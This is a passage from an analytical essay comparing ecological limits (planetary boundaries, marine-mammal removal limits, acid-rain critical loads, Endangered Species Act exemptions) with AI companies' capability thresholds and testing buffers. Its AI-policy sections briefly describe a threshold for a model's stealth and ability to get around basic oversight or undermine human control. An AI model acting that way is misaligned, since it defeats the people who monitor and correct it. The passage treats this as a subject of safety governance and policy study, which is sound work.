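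Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). They wrote that they had never claimed biodiversity had a global tipping point, and that their 2015 paper had plainly distinguished boundaries from tipping points. They included biodiversity because living things help to regulate the climate and the water cycle. In a later reply, they compared a tipping point to a cliff and a planetary boundary to a fence near it. The critics, in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* (2018), found the comparison entertaining but not useful, because they still could not tell what the new biodiversity metrics meant or how anyone would measure them.

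The defenders were right that the critics had confused boundaries with tipping points. But describing a boundary as a safe distance from a tipping point fits poorly where nobody claims a tipping point exists. The limit on extinctions may still be a sensible way to slow a harmful loss. Its supporters then have to justify it without relying on distance from a sudden collapse, and explain why ten extinctions per million species a year is a better limit than five or twenty.

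### Whether a limit licenses the damage below it

The critics also charged that limits encourage people to do harm up to them. The biogeochemist William Schlesinger had raised a related worry in a commentary published with the first planetary boundaries paper. Time (2009) quoted him as writing that changes in the planet's chemistry should alarm people "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon". The magazine added that a boundary might lead policymakers to believe they could safely pollute up to it.

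Montoya and colleagues called this an "acute moral hazard". They argued that people will conclude they can keep depleting the planet if it is not visibly collapsing. They also cited European forests, where advisers who wanted to keep timber production from tipping had recommended thinning the trees and planting hardier species, which endangered old forests and the wildlife that depended on them. Brook and colleagues worried that people who think they are below a tipping point will become complacent, and that people who think they have passed it will become fatalistic.

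Rockström, Richardson and Steffen were astonished by the charge that people would relax once they met a planetary boundary. They pointed out that returning to the extinction limit would take an enormous change in how people use land and sea, and that countries would have to keep up the effort to stay within it. After governments phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone, they did not start using them again once the ozone layer was back within its boundary. The three scientists also noted that their critics had praised a United Nations target to protect 17 percent of the world's land, although by the same reasoning people would presumably relax once they met that target too.

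Some evidence supports the charge that people who want to do more of something treat a limit on it as a target, though the evidence comes from other kinds of limits. In its 2021 answer, Hillebrand's team wrote that when scientists give a range for a sustainable catch, officials tend to set fishing quotas towards the top of it. Farmers often use the highest permitted amount of pesticide, even where they could use half as much without losing yield.

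These examples do not show that a limit makes things worse, because they do not compare the catch under a quota with what boats would have taken without one. In most fisheries, boats would probably have taken more. The charge that a limit does harm is more convincing when the limit is looser than existing practice, or replaces a rule that discouraged all damage. For example, a government that wanted to clear forest could have cited the room left under the 2009 cropland boundary. The world has already exceeded seven of the boundaries, so there is no room left under those to cite.

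One remedy is to combine a limit with a charge for damage below it, so that a factory pays for each tonne of waste and must also stop at 100 tonnes. This would answer most of the critics' objection, and it would also fit Hillebrand's finding that small pressures can do a great deal of harm. He says in Inside Biodiversity's *Can We Detect Tipping Points in the Biosphere?* that it is wrong to think about biodiversity in terms of "below and above the threshold", and a charge on every tonne avoids this while keeping the limit.

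### How an unknown cliff becomes a slope

People who weigh costs and benefits have a further argument, which holds even if harm really does jump. Return to the lake that too many farms will turn murky. Suppose the council knows that the lake will tip somewhere between 40 and 80 farms and considers every point in that range equally likely. If losing the clear water would cost $40 million, the expected loss is:

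Expected loss = L × (x − a) / (b − a)

- L is the loss if the lake tips, here $40 million.
- x is the number of farms.
- a and b are the lowest and highest places where the tipping point might be, here 40 and 80.

The fraction is the chance that the tipping point lies at or below x. With 50 farms, the council has reached 10 of the 40 possible tipping points, so the chance is one in four and the expected loss is $10 million. Each additional farm adds $1 million to the expected loss. The harm itself would happen all at once, but the expected harm rises steadily because nobody knows where the tipping point is.

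This gives the council a price for each farm's share of the risk, which defenders of caps said nobody could calculate. Before any building starts, the council could plan to approve farms as long as the next one was worth more than $1 million. It could also charge every new farm that amount.

The price should rise if the council can see that the lake is still clear. Suppose 60 farms are operating and the lake has not tipped. The tipping point must then lie between 60 and 80 farms, and the next farm has a one in 20 chance of tipping the lake.

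| Farms | Chance the lake has tipped, judged in advance | Expected loss, judged in advance | Risk from one more farm if the lake is still clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0% | $0 | $1.0 million |
| 50 | 25% | $10 million | $1.3 million |
| 60 | 50% | $20 million | $2.0 million |
| 70 | 75% | $30 million | $4.0 million |

The council was therefore wrong to be reassured when the previous farm did no harm, at least with these odds. Each harmless farm leaves fewer places where the tipping point could be, so the next farm is more likely to reach it. The council is worse off if the lake responds slowly, because the water could still be clear after the last farm has pushed the lake past the tipping point.

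The slope also affects the choice between a price and a cap. In Weitzman's comparison, a cap is better when each further unit of pollution does much more harm than the one before. Here each farm between 40 and 80 adds the same $1 million of expected harm, so the price is better by his formula. If scientists could narrow the range to between 58 and 62 farms, each farm within it would add $10 million of expected harm and each farm below it none, and a cap at 58 would be an obvious choice. The case for a cap therefore becomes stronger as people learn where the tipping point is, and not knowing where it lies is a weaker argument for a cap than supporters of fixed limits often suppose.

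The weakest part of this reasoning is the odds, which the council made up. If it had put the top of the range at 180 farms instead of 80, the initial price would have fallen from $1 million to less than $300,000. Real ranges can be just as uncertain. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* discusses a proposed biodiversity limit based on how many individual plants and animals remain compared with an undisturbed ecosystem. Scientists put the danger point somewhere between 30 and 90 percent. Much of the world's land has already fallen below 90 percent, yet most of its ecosystems still function, so either the damage is delayed or the cautious end of the range is too strict. A price calculated by treating every point in that range as equally likely would be precise only because of that assumption.

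The loss is also still all or nothing. A council with a one-in-four chance of losing $40 million will lose either the full amount or nothing, not the $10 million average. A country with 400 similar lakes, each with 50 farms, could sensibly plan on losing about 100 lakes and decide whether the farms were worth it. People have only one planet, so the average doesn't describe any outcome they could face. They can give extra weight to the worst outcome, as economists do when they allow for risk aversion, but they still have to choose how much.

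Finally, the formula assumes the first 40 farms do no harm. Hillebrand's results suggest they probably do some, so the council should add that gradual damage to the risk of tipping.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

AI developers likewise do not know whether the danger from biological weapons rises steadily or jumps as models become more capable, and they cannot tell exactly when a model passes the threshold they have chosen.

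In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to some of its models. These safeguards are mainly meant to keep people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The central safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. The company also restricted access to the model's weights, vetted users who needed an exemption from the classifiers, and paid outsiders to find ways around them.

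Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and when a model was clearly close to one, the company added the safeguards as a precaution without waiting for proof that the model had passed the threshold. Under a safe minimum standard, a developer is supposed to treat doubt as a reason for restraint, as Anthropic did here. The decision also fits Ciriacy-Wantrup's condition that restraint should cost little, because Anthropic reported that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the precaution meant giving up a profitable model.

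The threshold still separated models in February 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, under the stronger protections and left Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, under the lighter ones. A threshold like this can be useful even if danger rises smoothly, because a company cannot easily install a slightly stronger classifier for each slightly stronger model. At some point it has to decide that a model needs the full set of stronger protections.

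Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead it acted without proof, and it admitted that the "zone of ambiguity" in its biology results made for a weak public case. Montoya and colleagues had similarly warned ecologists that people may stop trusting scientists if they announce that the world has crossed a critical line and nothing visible follows. A developer can reduce this risk by saying that it is acting because it cannot rule out the danger, and by not presenting its safeguards as proof that the danger has arrived.

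### What happened in the laboratory

Better evidence has to come from watching people do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised controlled trial of whether large language models (the AI behind chatbots) help novices with complex biology in a real laboratory. Chance determines who gets the help, so any difference between the groups probably comes from the help rather than the people.

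The models did not increase the share of novices who completed the work in the time available. Further analysis suggested that novices with a model found it easier to start a task and got further through the steps. This result is weaker because the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and examining data in many ways will turn up some differences by chance.

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between the models' high test scores and their limited help in the laboratory. Experts write most of the tests in technical language, and a model that answers an expert's question well may not help a beginner who does not know what to ask. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. But the trial may have underestimated what a more practised user could do, because participants had only four hours of training and some hardly used the models, while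 others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) with them.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as its most capable model. The trial is good evidence that the earlier models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within a short period, but much weaker evidence about the models available by the time it was published.

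Researchers can work faster if participants stay at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming skills, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Studies like this can show whether a model helps with planning and analysis, which is part of what a weapon-maker would need, but not whether someone can keep cells alive in a dish. Groups this small are also better suited to measuring a large average benefit than to finding where that benefit begins.

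### Steps, slopes and long tasks

Dangerous capability could rise gradually when measured by success at single steps, but sharply when measured by success at a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps, a beginner has the same chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the project.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
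| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a model raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 70 percent, the average person gets through a little over two steps instead of one, but almost nobody finishes. This is roughly the pattern in the laboratory trial. If a later model raises the chance from 80 to 90 percent, the number who finish more than triples, even though the improvement per step is smaller. A developer that tested only for completed projects would see little change for several generations of models and then a sudden rise.

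Unlike in this example, people working on real projects can repeat a failed step, which would make finishing more likely at every level. One step may also be much harder than the others, perhaps because it requires practical skill. In that case, better advice on the other nine would achieve little, and the danger would jump when a model, a robot or a helpful technician solved the tenth. Nobody has established whether biological weapons are closer to the example or to the case with one hard step, and the answer may differ from one weapon to another.

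The people who might misuse a model also differ. Each will either succeed or fail, but a trained biologist may need only a little help and a beginner a great deal. As models improve, the number of people who could succeed may therefore rise smoothly, just as the number of murky lakes does. The danger could still be large, because a single success could kill many people. But no particular test score would mark where the danger begins, and a developer choosing a threshold would be deciding how many potential attackers it is willing to help.

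To find out whether capability rises in steps, researchers would need to give the same tasks to similar groups of novices using successive generations of models, and record how far each person got as well as who finished. The groups would also need to be large. If 5 percent of novices finish without help and a model doubles that to 10 percent, a trial needs more than 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With fewer people, a trial could easily miss a real doubling, much as noise hid the tipping points in Hillebrand's simulations.

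To keep such a trial from becoming outdated as newer models appear, researchers could run it continuously, giving each new model to new participants. They could also test the hardest steps separately, which takes less time than testing the whole project. If some new participants always used an older model and others used none, the researchers could tell whether results had improved because the models were better or because people had become more used to working with AI.

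## How a limit is set when the tipping point is unknown

Officials usually have to set a limit long before anyone has run trials like these. Planetary scientists place each boundary at the cautious end of a zone of uncertainty, but they still have to estimate where that zone begins. American wildlife officials and European air-pollution negotiators wrote other methods into law in 1994. AI companies have been working out their own since 2023.

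### Potential biological removal

Fishing nets and ships kill whales, dolphins and seals by accident. Under the US Marine Mammal Protection Act, the deaths people cause in each stock (a population that officials manage as a unit) must stay below a yearly limit called potential biological removal, or PBR. Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, give the formula from the Act:

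PBR = Nmin × ½ Rmax × Fr

- Nmin is a minimum estimate of the number of animals in the stock.
- Rmax is the fastest the stock can grow in a year, after natural deaths.
- Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1.0. Officials use a low factor for stocks in trouble, and the default for an endangered species is 0.1.

For a stock of at least 10,000 animals that can grow by 4 percent a year, with a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 100 deaths a year. If the species were endangered, the limit would be 20.

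By limiting the share of animals killed each year, officials can choose roughly how full a habitat will be without knowing how many animals it could support or how few would be too few. In the simplest model of population growth, a small stock grows at its maximum rate, and its percentage growth rate falls steadily to zero as it fills its habitat. If people kill 2 percent of the animals each year, a stock that can grow by 4 percent settles at half of what the habitat can hold. If they kill 1 percent, as a recovery factor of 0.5 allows, it settles at three quarters. With a factor of 0.1, it settles at 95 percent.

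The biologist Paul Wade worked out how cautious the numbers had to be in computer simulations published in 1998. He assumed that people killed exactly the permitted number of animals each year, and he required at least 95 percent of the simulated populations to pass two tests. Populations that started at their most productive size, where they add the most animals each year, had to be at or above that size after 20 years. Populations that started at 30 percent of what the habitat could hold had to reach their most productive size within 100 years.

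Both whales and seals passed when Nmin was set at about the 20th percentile of the survey estimate, which has roughly an 80 percent chance of being below the true number. Wade then added plausible biases to the data, and the populations still passed when the recovery factor was 0.5. A factor of 0.5 would, for example, exactly offset a count that missed half of all deaths.

The formula therefore has two safety margins. The minimum estimate allows for random error that surveyors can measure, and the recovery factor allows for mistakes they don't know about.

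Wade's tests also include the value judgements that 95 percent is safe enough and that a century is soon enough for a recovery. These choices are easy to see and change, and Wade showed how to calculate limits for other goals. A country that wanted its whales to recover within 50 years could rerun the simulations with that requirement. The simulations show that the rule works if the population model is roughly right, but not whether real marine mammals recovered under it.

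### What a better survey is worth

The most useful feature of PBR is that worse data produce a lower limit. For the distribution that Wade used, the minimum estimate is:

Nmin = N / exp(0.84 × √ln(1 + CV²))

Here N is the survey's best estimate and CV is its typical error as a share of that estimate. Suppose three surveys all give a best estimate of 12,000 animals but differ in precision. With 4 percent growth and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limits would be:

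| Typical error of the survey | Minimum estimate | Deaths allowed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10,200 | 102 |
| 50% | 8,100 | 81 |
| 80% | 6,600 | 66 |

A fishing fleet has a reason to pay for more survey flights if they could raise its limit from 66 deaths to 102. Under many other rules, people who benefit from a loose limit are better off if no one investigates closely.

This incentive applies only to the survey of living animals. Officials compare the limit with the number of deaths, and a poor count of deaths is usually too low. A fleet with no observers on board will report fewer dead dolphins, and the limit does not fall to compensate unless officials lower the recovery factor. The formula also needs at least one survey, because officials cannot calculate a limit without a minimum population estimate.

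### Critical loads for acid rain

Acid rain falls on many lakes and forests that differ in how much acid they can take. Soil formed from limestone, for example, neutralises acid more readily than soil formed from granite. European negotiators therefore could not use a single formula, as they might for one population. They instead used the critical load, an estimate of how much pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant harm.

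*Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of critical loads to discussions in 1982. Industry and negotiators had asked for a sounder basis for pollution controls. Many scientists were sceptical at first, but a series of workshops persuaded them. In 1988 the governing body of Europe's air-pollution treaty decided to base its next talks on critical loads and asked every country to map its own. The Netherlands prepared manuals so that the maps would be comparable.

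To calculate a critical load, scientists needed a chemical measure that could stand in for biological harm. Acid rain releases aluminium, which harms fish and tree roots. For lakes, they mostly used the water's capacity to neutralise acid, and for forests they used the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water. They could then estimate how much acid a particular lake or forest could receive each year before its chemistry became dangerous.

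Mapmakers divided Europe into squares 150 kilometres across, some of which contained up to 100,000 critical loads. If they had set each square's limit at its lowest critical load, one unusually sensitive pond could have determined the limit for the whole square. For the 1994 talks they used the fifth percentile instead, so that meeting the limit would protect 95 percent of the ecosystem area in each square.

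Even this limit was out of reach in many places, so negotiators agreed to close a fixed percentage of the gap between the acid falling there and the critical load. Suppose a square receives 100 units of acid and has a critical load of 20. The gap is 80 units, and closing 60 percent of it brings the acid down to 52. Nearly all the lakes there are then safe if most can tolerate 60 units, but most still receive too much acid if they can tolerate only 40.

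### How the negotiators fell short on purpose

Negotiators relied on RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. It combined each country's emissions and cleanup costs with data on where the pollution travelled and how sensitive the ground was where it fell. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, write that countries had been heading towards an equal cut of 60 percent each. Using RAINS, they found they could protect ecosystems at lower cost by cutting emissions most where cleanup was cheap or the acid landed on sensitive soil. Hordijk and Amann put the saving at several billion euros a year. Both led work on the model, so they are not neutral judges of its value.

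In 1992 negotiators asked for a range of scenarios. In the one they largely adopted, 7 percent of ecosystems would still receive more sulphur than their critical load, down from 30 percent in 1990. Thirty-three governments signed the resulting protocol in Oslo in 1994.

The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Tractatenblad, 1994) commits countries to bring sulphur below critical loads in the long term, as far as possible "without entailing excessive costs". This is close to a safe minimum standard, but the signatories agreed how far everyone would fall short of the critical loads as a first step, instead of leaving each government to decide later what cost was excessive. They also listed each country's emission limits and compliance dates.

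For a later protocol, signed in 1999, negotiators changed the measure. They took the amount by which each ecosystem exceeded its critical load, multiplied it by the ecosystem's area and added up the results. The total changes smoothly as pollution falls, which makes it easier to find the cheapest set of cuts. Using it also means treating twice the excess as twice the harm, although a critical load was supposed to mark where harm begins, not how fast it grows. At least for ecosystems already above their critical loads, the negotiators were now weighing small changes in acid rather than applying a fixed limit.

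Critical loads depend on chemical proxies and on the choice of the fifth percentile, both uncertain. Modellers for the European Union's acidification strategy found that some of the most important uncertainties made little difference to the cheapest plan for closing half the gap to the critical loads. A country far above a limit can start cutting emissions before anyone knows exactly where the limit is.

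PBR falls automatically when evidence is poor, but critical loads do not. The Oslo definition covers harm "according to present knowledge", so an undetected effect does not lower the limit. The fifth percentile protects delicate ecosystems that scientists know about, but it does not allow for damage they have overlooked.

### Buffers between AI tests

Wade could test his rule on simulated whales because biologists know roughly how whale populations grow. AI developers have no comparable model of how AI systems gain dangerous abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its higher safety levels described systems that "have never been built before", whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist. Developers therefore base their margins on how quickly models improve between tests.

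Anthropic's first policy, for example, required a test after each fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level. Suppose a model trained with 10 units of effective compute falls just below the warning level. The dangerous level should then be no lower than about 60 units, and the next test is due at 40. The model tested at 40 units sets off the warning, and the company can still increase its compute by half before reaching the dangerous level.

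The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. If the true buffer were only threefold, the dangerous level would be at 30 units, and the company would pass it before the next test. Nobody can measure the buffer without training the dangerous model, so the company has to infer it from how earlier models improved.

Better prompts and tools also improve models after training, so the Anthropic policy that took effect in May 2025 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of such improvements, whichever came first. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it could not measure them directly.

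Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead ties testing to events. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for any later version that is notably more capable, if it believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Between full assessments, it runs early-warning tests with "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next one. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust the alerts.

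The company can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This is sensible when the threshold was set too low, but the company makes that judgment about its own model and sets the new threshold itself.

An early warning matters most for Google DeepMind's first critical level for accelerating AI research. A model reaches this level when people have already used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. That definition leaves no margin, so any advance notice has to come from the alert threshold.

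Testing on time is not enough if the tests are weak. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found that nine of twelve company policies specified when or how often to test, but only seven committed to bringing out a model's full abilities during the tests.

### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

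An alert threshold is a warning that a model may be nearing a critical level, much like the trigger that fisheries managers set above their limit. A tracked level is a separate limit for a smaller harm. A model reaches it when it could contribute to "significant" harm, and the company must then assess the risk and add proportionate safeguards, even if the model is nowhere near a critical level.

The company has defined two so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and applies when a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to learn and use facts about the setting it runs in.

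In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review, a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the change but found the definitions too loose. A lower threshold gives earlier warning only if testers can recognise when a model crosses it. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the company does not explain where one ends and the other begins. The reviewer also found the stealth level vague and could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

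In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed setting the lower of two thresholds at one hundredth of the upper one. Both are measured as the yearly probability of catastrophe before safeguards. If the upper threshold were one in 10,000, the lower would be one in a million. This makes the gap explicit, but the possible values for the upper threshold run from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion, a millionfold range that is much larger than the hundredfold gap.

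### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

The 2025 Anthropic policy, which the company has since replaced, put the burden of proof on the developer when test results were unclear. Testers had to show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and add the stronger safeguards. It then had to confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need the next level of protection. Without that second step, a company could add one set of safeguards and stop investigating.

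Google DeepMind defines one threshold in a similar way. A model reaches the stealth level when the company "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, the model's abilities would let it significantly undermine human control.

These rules come closest to PBR, because under both, weaker evidence leads to more caution. PBR uses a minimum population estimate that should have about an 80 percent chance of being below the true population. But neither the Anthropic rule nor the stealth level specifies how unlikely danger must be before a company can rule it out.

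A developer could supply that number. Suppose it considers a model dangerous if the model completes a certain task in more than 10 percent of attempts. If the model fails all ten attempts in a test, the best estimate of its success rate is zero. But a model that succeeds 15 percent of the time would also fail all ten about one time in five. A developer applying the same level of caution as in the whale formula would use the 15 percent figure and treat the model as dangerous until it had run more tests.

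| Attempts, all failed | Success rate the developer should assume | Below the 10% limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15% | No |
| 20 | 8% | Yes |
| 60 | 3% | Yes |

The developer would then have a reason to pay for more tests, just as the fishing fleet has a reason to pay for survey flights. But more attempts do not reduce bias. If the testers use poor prompts, the model may fail 60 times at something a skilled attacker could get it to do on the second try. Wade dealt with bias by halving the limit. A developer could also lower its limit, but it would have no simulations to show by how much.

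The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's AI law, also calls for a safety margin. The code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The margin must take into account how a model might improve after the assessment, how much the tests may have missed, and how users might get around the safeguards. Wade's recovery factor was meant to cover the same kinds of error, but the code lets companies choose the size of the margin.

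### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want a threshold that outsiders can check have mostly chosen training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

Engineers can estimate the total number of operations before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the EU's threshold and far below the American ones.

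A compute threshold is a stand-in for danger, much as the chemistry of a lake stands in for the health of its fish. But the effect of aluminium on fish stays the same from year to year, while engineers are working to get more ability out of each unit of computation. If their improvements halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below even the EU's threshold. Critics therefore say that a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. It can also catch harmless ones, because as computation becomes cheaper, more developers will train unremarkable models above the threshold.

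Defenders reply that the threshold only selects which models to examine, just as a tax office that audits every company above a certain size is not accusing large companies of fraud. This answers the complaint about harmless models better than the one about dangerous models, because an unnecessary examination takes some time and money, while a dangerous model below the threshold may never be examined. If computation is only a filter, lawmakers have good reason to set the threshold low and to lower it as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate individual models that fall below it.

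Anthropic's measure of effective compute corrects part of the drift by adjusting for better methods. But the adjustment depends on the developer's own estimate of how much its methods have improved, so an outsider can no longer check the measure by counting chips and hours.

### Which way weak evidence pushes

AI companies and lawmakers use several of these methods together, and a weak test affects each one differently.

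| AI method | Effect of weak or missing evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Acting unless the danger can be ruled out | Tighter: the developer must add safeguards |
| Safety margin in the EU code | Tighter in principle, but the company chooses by how much |
| Fixed buffer between tests | None, unless the developer widens it |
| Compute threshold | None |
| Threshold that applies once tests show a model has reached it | Looser: the model passes |
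| Allowance for rivals' models or past incidents | Often looser |

Google DeepMind uses methods from both ends of the table. Its stealth level becomes stricter when evidence is poor. For its other levels, the company treats a model as an acceptable risk if the assessment indicates that the model has not reached them. A test that reveals little of what a model can do tends to produce that result. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this by giving models extra tools and computation during testing, but it puts a model that fails in the same category whether the test was good or poor.

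The company may also accept weaker safeguards if records show few attempts to misuse models with similar abilities. A low count is reassuring only if someone has looked carefully for such attempts, just as a fishing fleet's report of few dead dolphins is reassuring only if the fleet carries observers.

Comparisons with rivals can loosen a limit even when its threshold stays fixed. Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI, and OpenAI defines its "High" level for biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. These baselines are fixed, so competitors' releases do not change whether a model reaches a given level. But when Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it may consider whether a rival's model has the same abilities and weaker protection. Each careless release by another developer can therefore weaken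 the safeguards that the threshold requires. If nobody has tested the rival's model properly, the comparison may also rest on an ability that the model does not have.

Moving every threshold to the stricter end of the table would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but also a reason to run tests that their models are likely to fail. Government biologists normally count the whales, whereas AI developers mostly test their own models, so outside testers would need to check that each model that failed had a fair chance to succeed.

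## What fixed limits did for species and fisheries

A limit works only if people keep to it. The longest test of a nearly absolute limit began in 1973, when the US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. The Act forbids federal agencies to fund, permit or carry out anything likely to jeopardise the survival of an officially listed species. Fisheries provide a second test, because American officials must keep catches within scientific advice, while European ministers set quotas above it for years.

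### The dam and the snail darter

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had almost finished the Tellico Dam in the mid-1970s when the government listed the snail darter as endangered. The three-inch fish lived in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. The Supreme Court stopped the project in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). Congress had already spent more than $100 million on the dam, but the judges concluded that Congress had meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost".

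Within months, Congress added an exemption by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, which can let a project go ahead even if a species may die out as a result. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets out the procedure. The committee consists of six senior federal officials and at least one other member, normally from an affected state. Five members must vote in favour, in person, and the committee's meetings and records must be open to the public. The committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, is in the public interest, and matters to a whole region or the nation. It must also order measures to reduce the harm.

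This is close to the searching process that Randall and Farmer later asked for. It also discourages people from creating their own emergency. Once an agency begins formal consultation with wildlife officials, it may not make irreversible commitments that rule out alternatives. An agency that does so cannot get an ordinary exemption, so rushing to build half a dam would not help its case.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. One member, President Carter's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Later that year Congress overrode the committee with a clause in a spending bill, and the reservoir flooded the valley. The snail darter survived because biologists moved some of the fish to other rivers and found more elsewhere. The government removed the species from the federal list of endangered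 and threatened wildlife in 2022.

The committee did exempt another project in 1979, the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on condition that its owners protect habitat for whooping cranes downstream. In 1992 it exempted 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. That exemption passed with the minimum five votes but faced legal problems, and the next administration withdrew the request for it.

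### Why so few people used the exit

The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017) reports only three exemption cases that reached a decision and three others that ended before one. Supporters of the safe minimum standard could take this as evidence that staying within a limit usually costs little, and that a public exemption process with demanding tests deters frivolous requests.

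But few agencies ever needed the exemption. When wildlife officials find that a project would jeopardise a species, they look for an alternative that would not, which their own rules require to be "economically and technologically feasible". Cost therefore affects the decision before anyone asks for an exemption. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined 88,290 consultations by the US Fish and Wildlife Service between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency had stopped no projects. The count alone does not show whether developers could nearly always protect species at a bearable cost or whether officials avoided saying no.

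Officials may soon consider costs even earlier. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) describes four rule changes proposed by the Trump administration that would give officials more room to weigh economic effects in decisions about protecting species.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

On 31 March 2026 the Endangered Species Committee met for the first time in more than thirty years and exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico. The species most at risk is the Rice's whale. About 51 were left at the latest estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

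In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service had concluded that the industry was likely to jeopardise the whale, mainly because ships might hit it. The agency also identified an alternative, developing technology to avoid collisions, and oil companies had been following its requirements. An ordinary application would therefore have had trouble passing the committee's first test.

The Defense Secretary used a separate clause, under which the committee "shall grant" an exemption if he finds it necessary for national security, a term the law does not define. He argued that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies. The United States was at war with Iran at the time, as Brown (2026) reported in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*. The members generally believed they had no power to refuse. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal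 on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026).

The exemption covers all current leases and new ones issued through 2029. It also led a judge to withdraw an order for a new study of the industry's effect on the whale (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026). In June another court dismissed a lawsuit by environmental groups that considered the 2025 protections too weak. Several lawsuits against the exemption itself were still pending in July (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision*, 2026).

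Strict tests for exemptions offer little protection when there is an easier way around them. Tellico failed the committee's tests, but Congress let it go ahead, and the Gulf exemption was granted without facing the tests. The whale is still protected by the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which has no comparable committee. For 51 animals, with 4 percent growth and the recovery factor for an endangered species, that Act's removal formula allows about 0.1 human-caused deaths a year, or one a decade.

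### Why survival rates prove little

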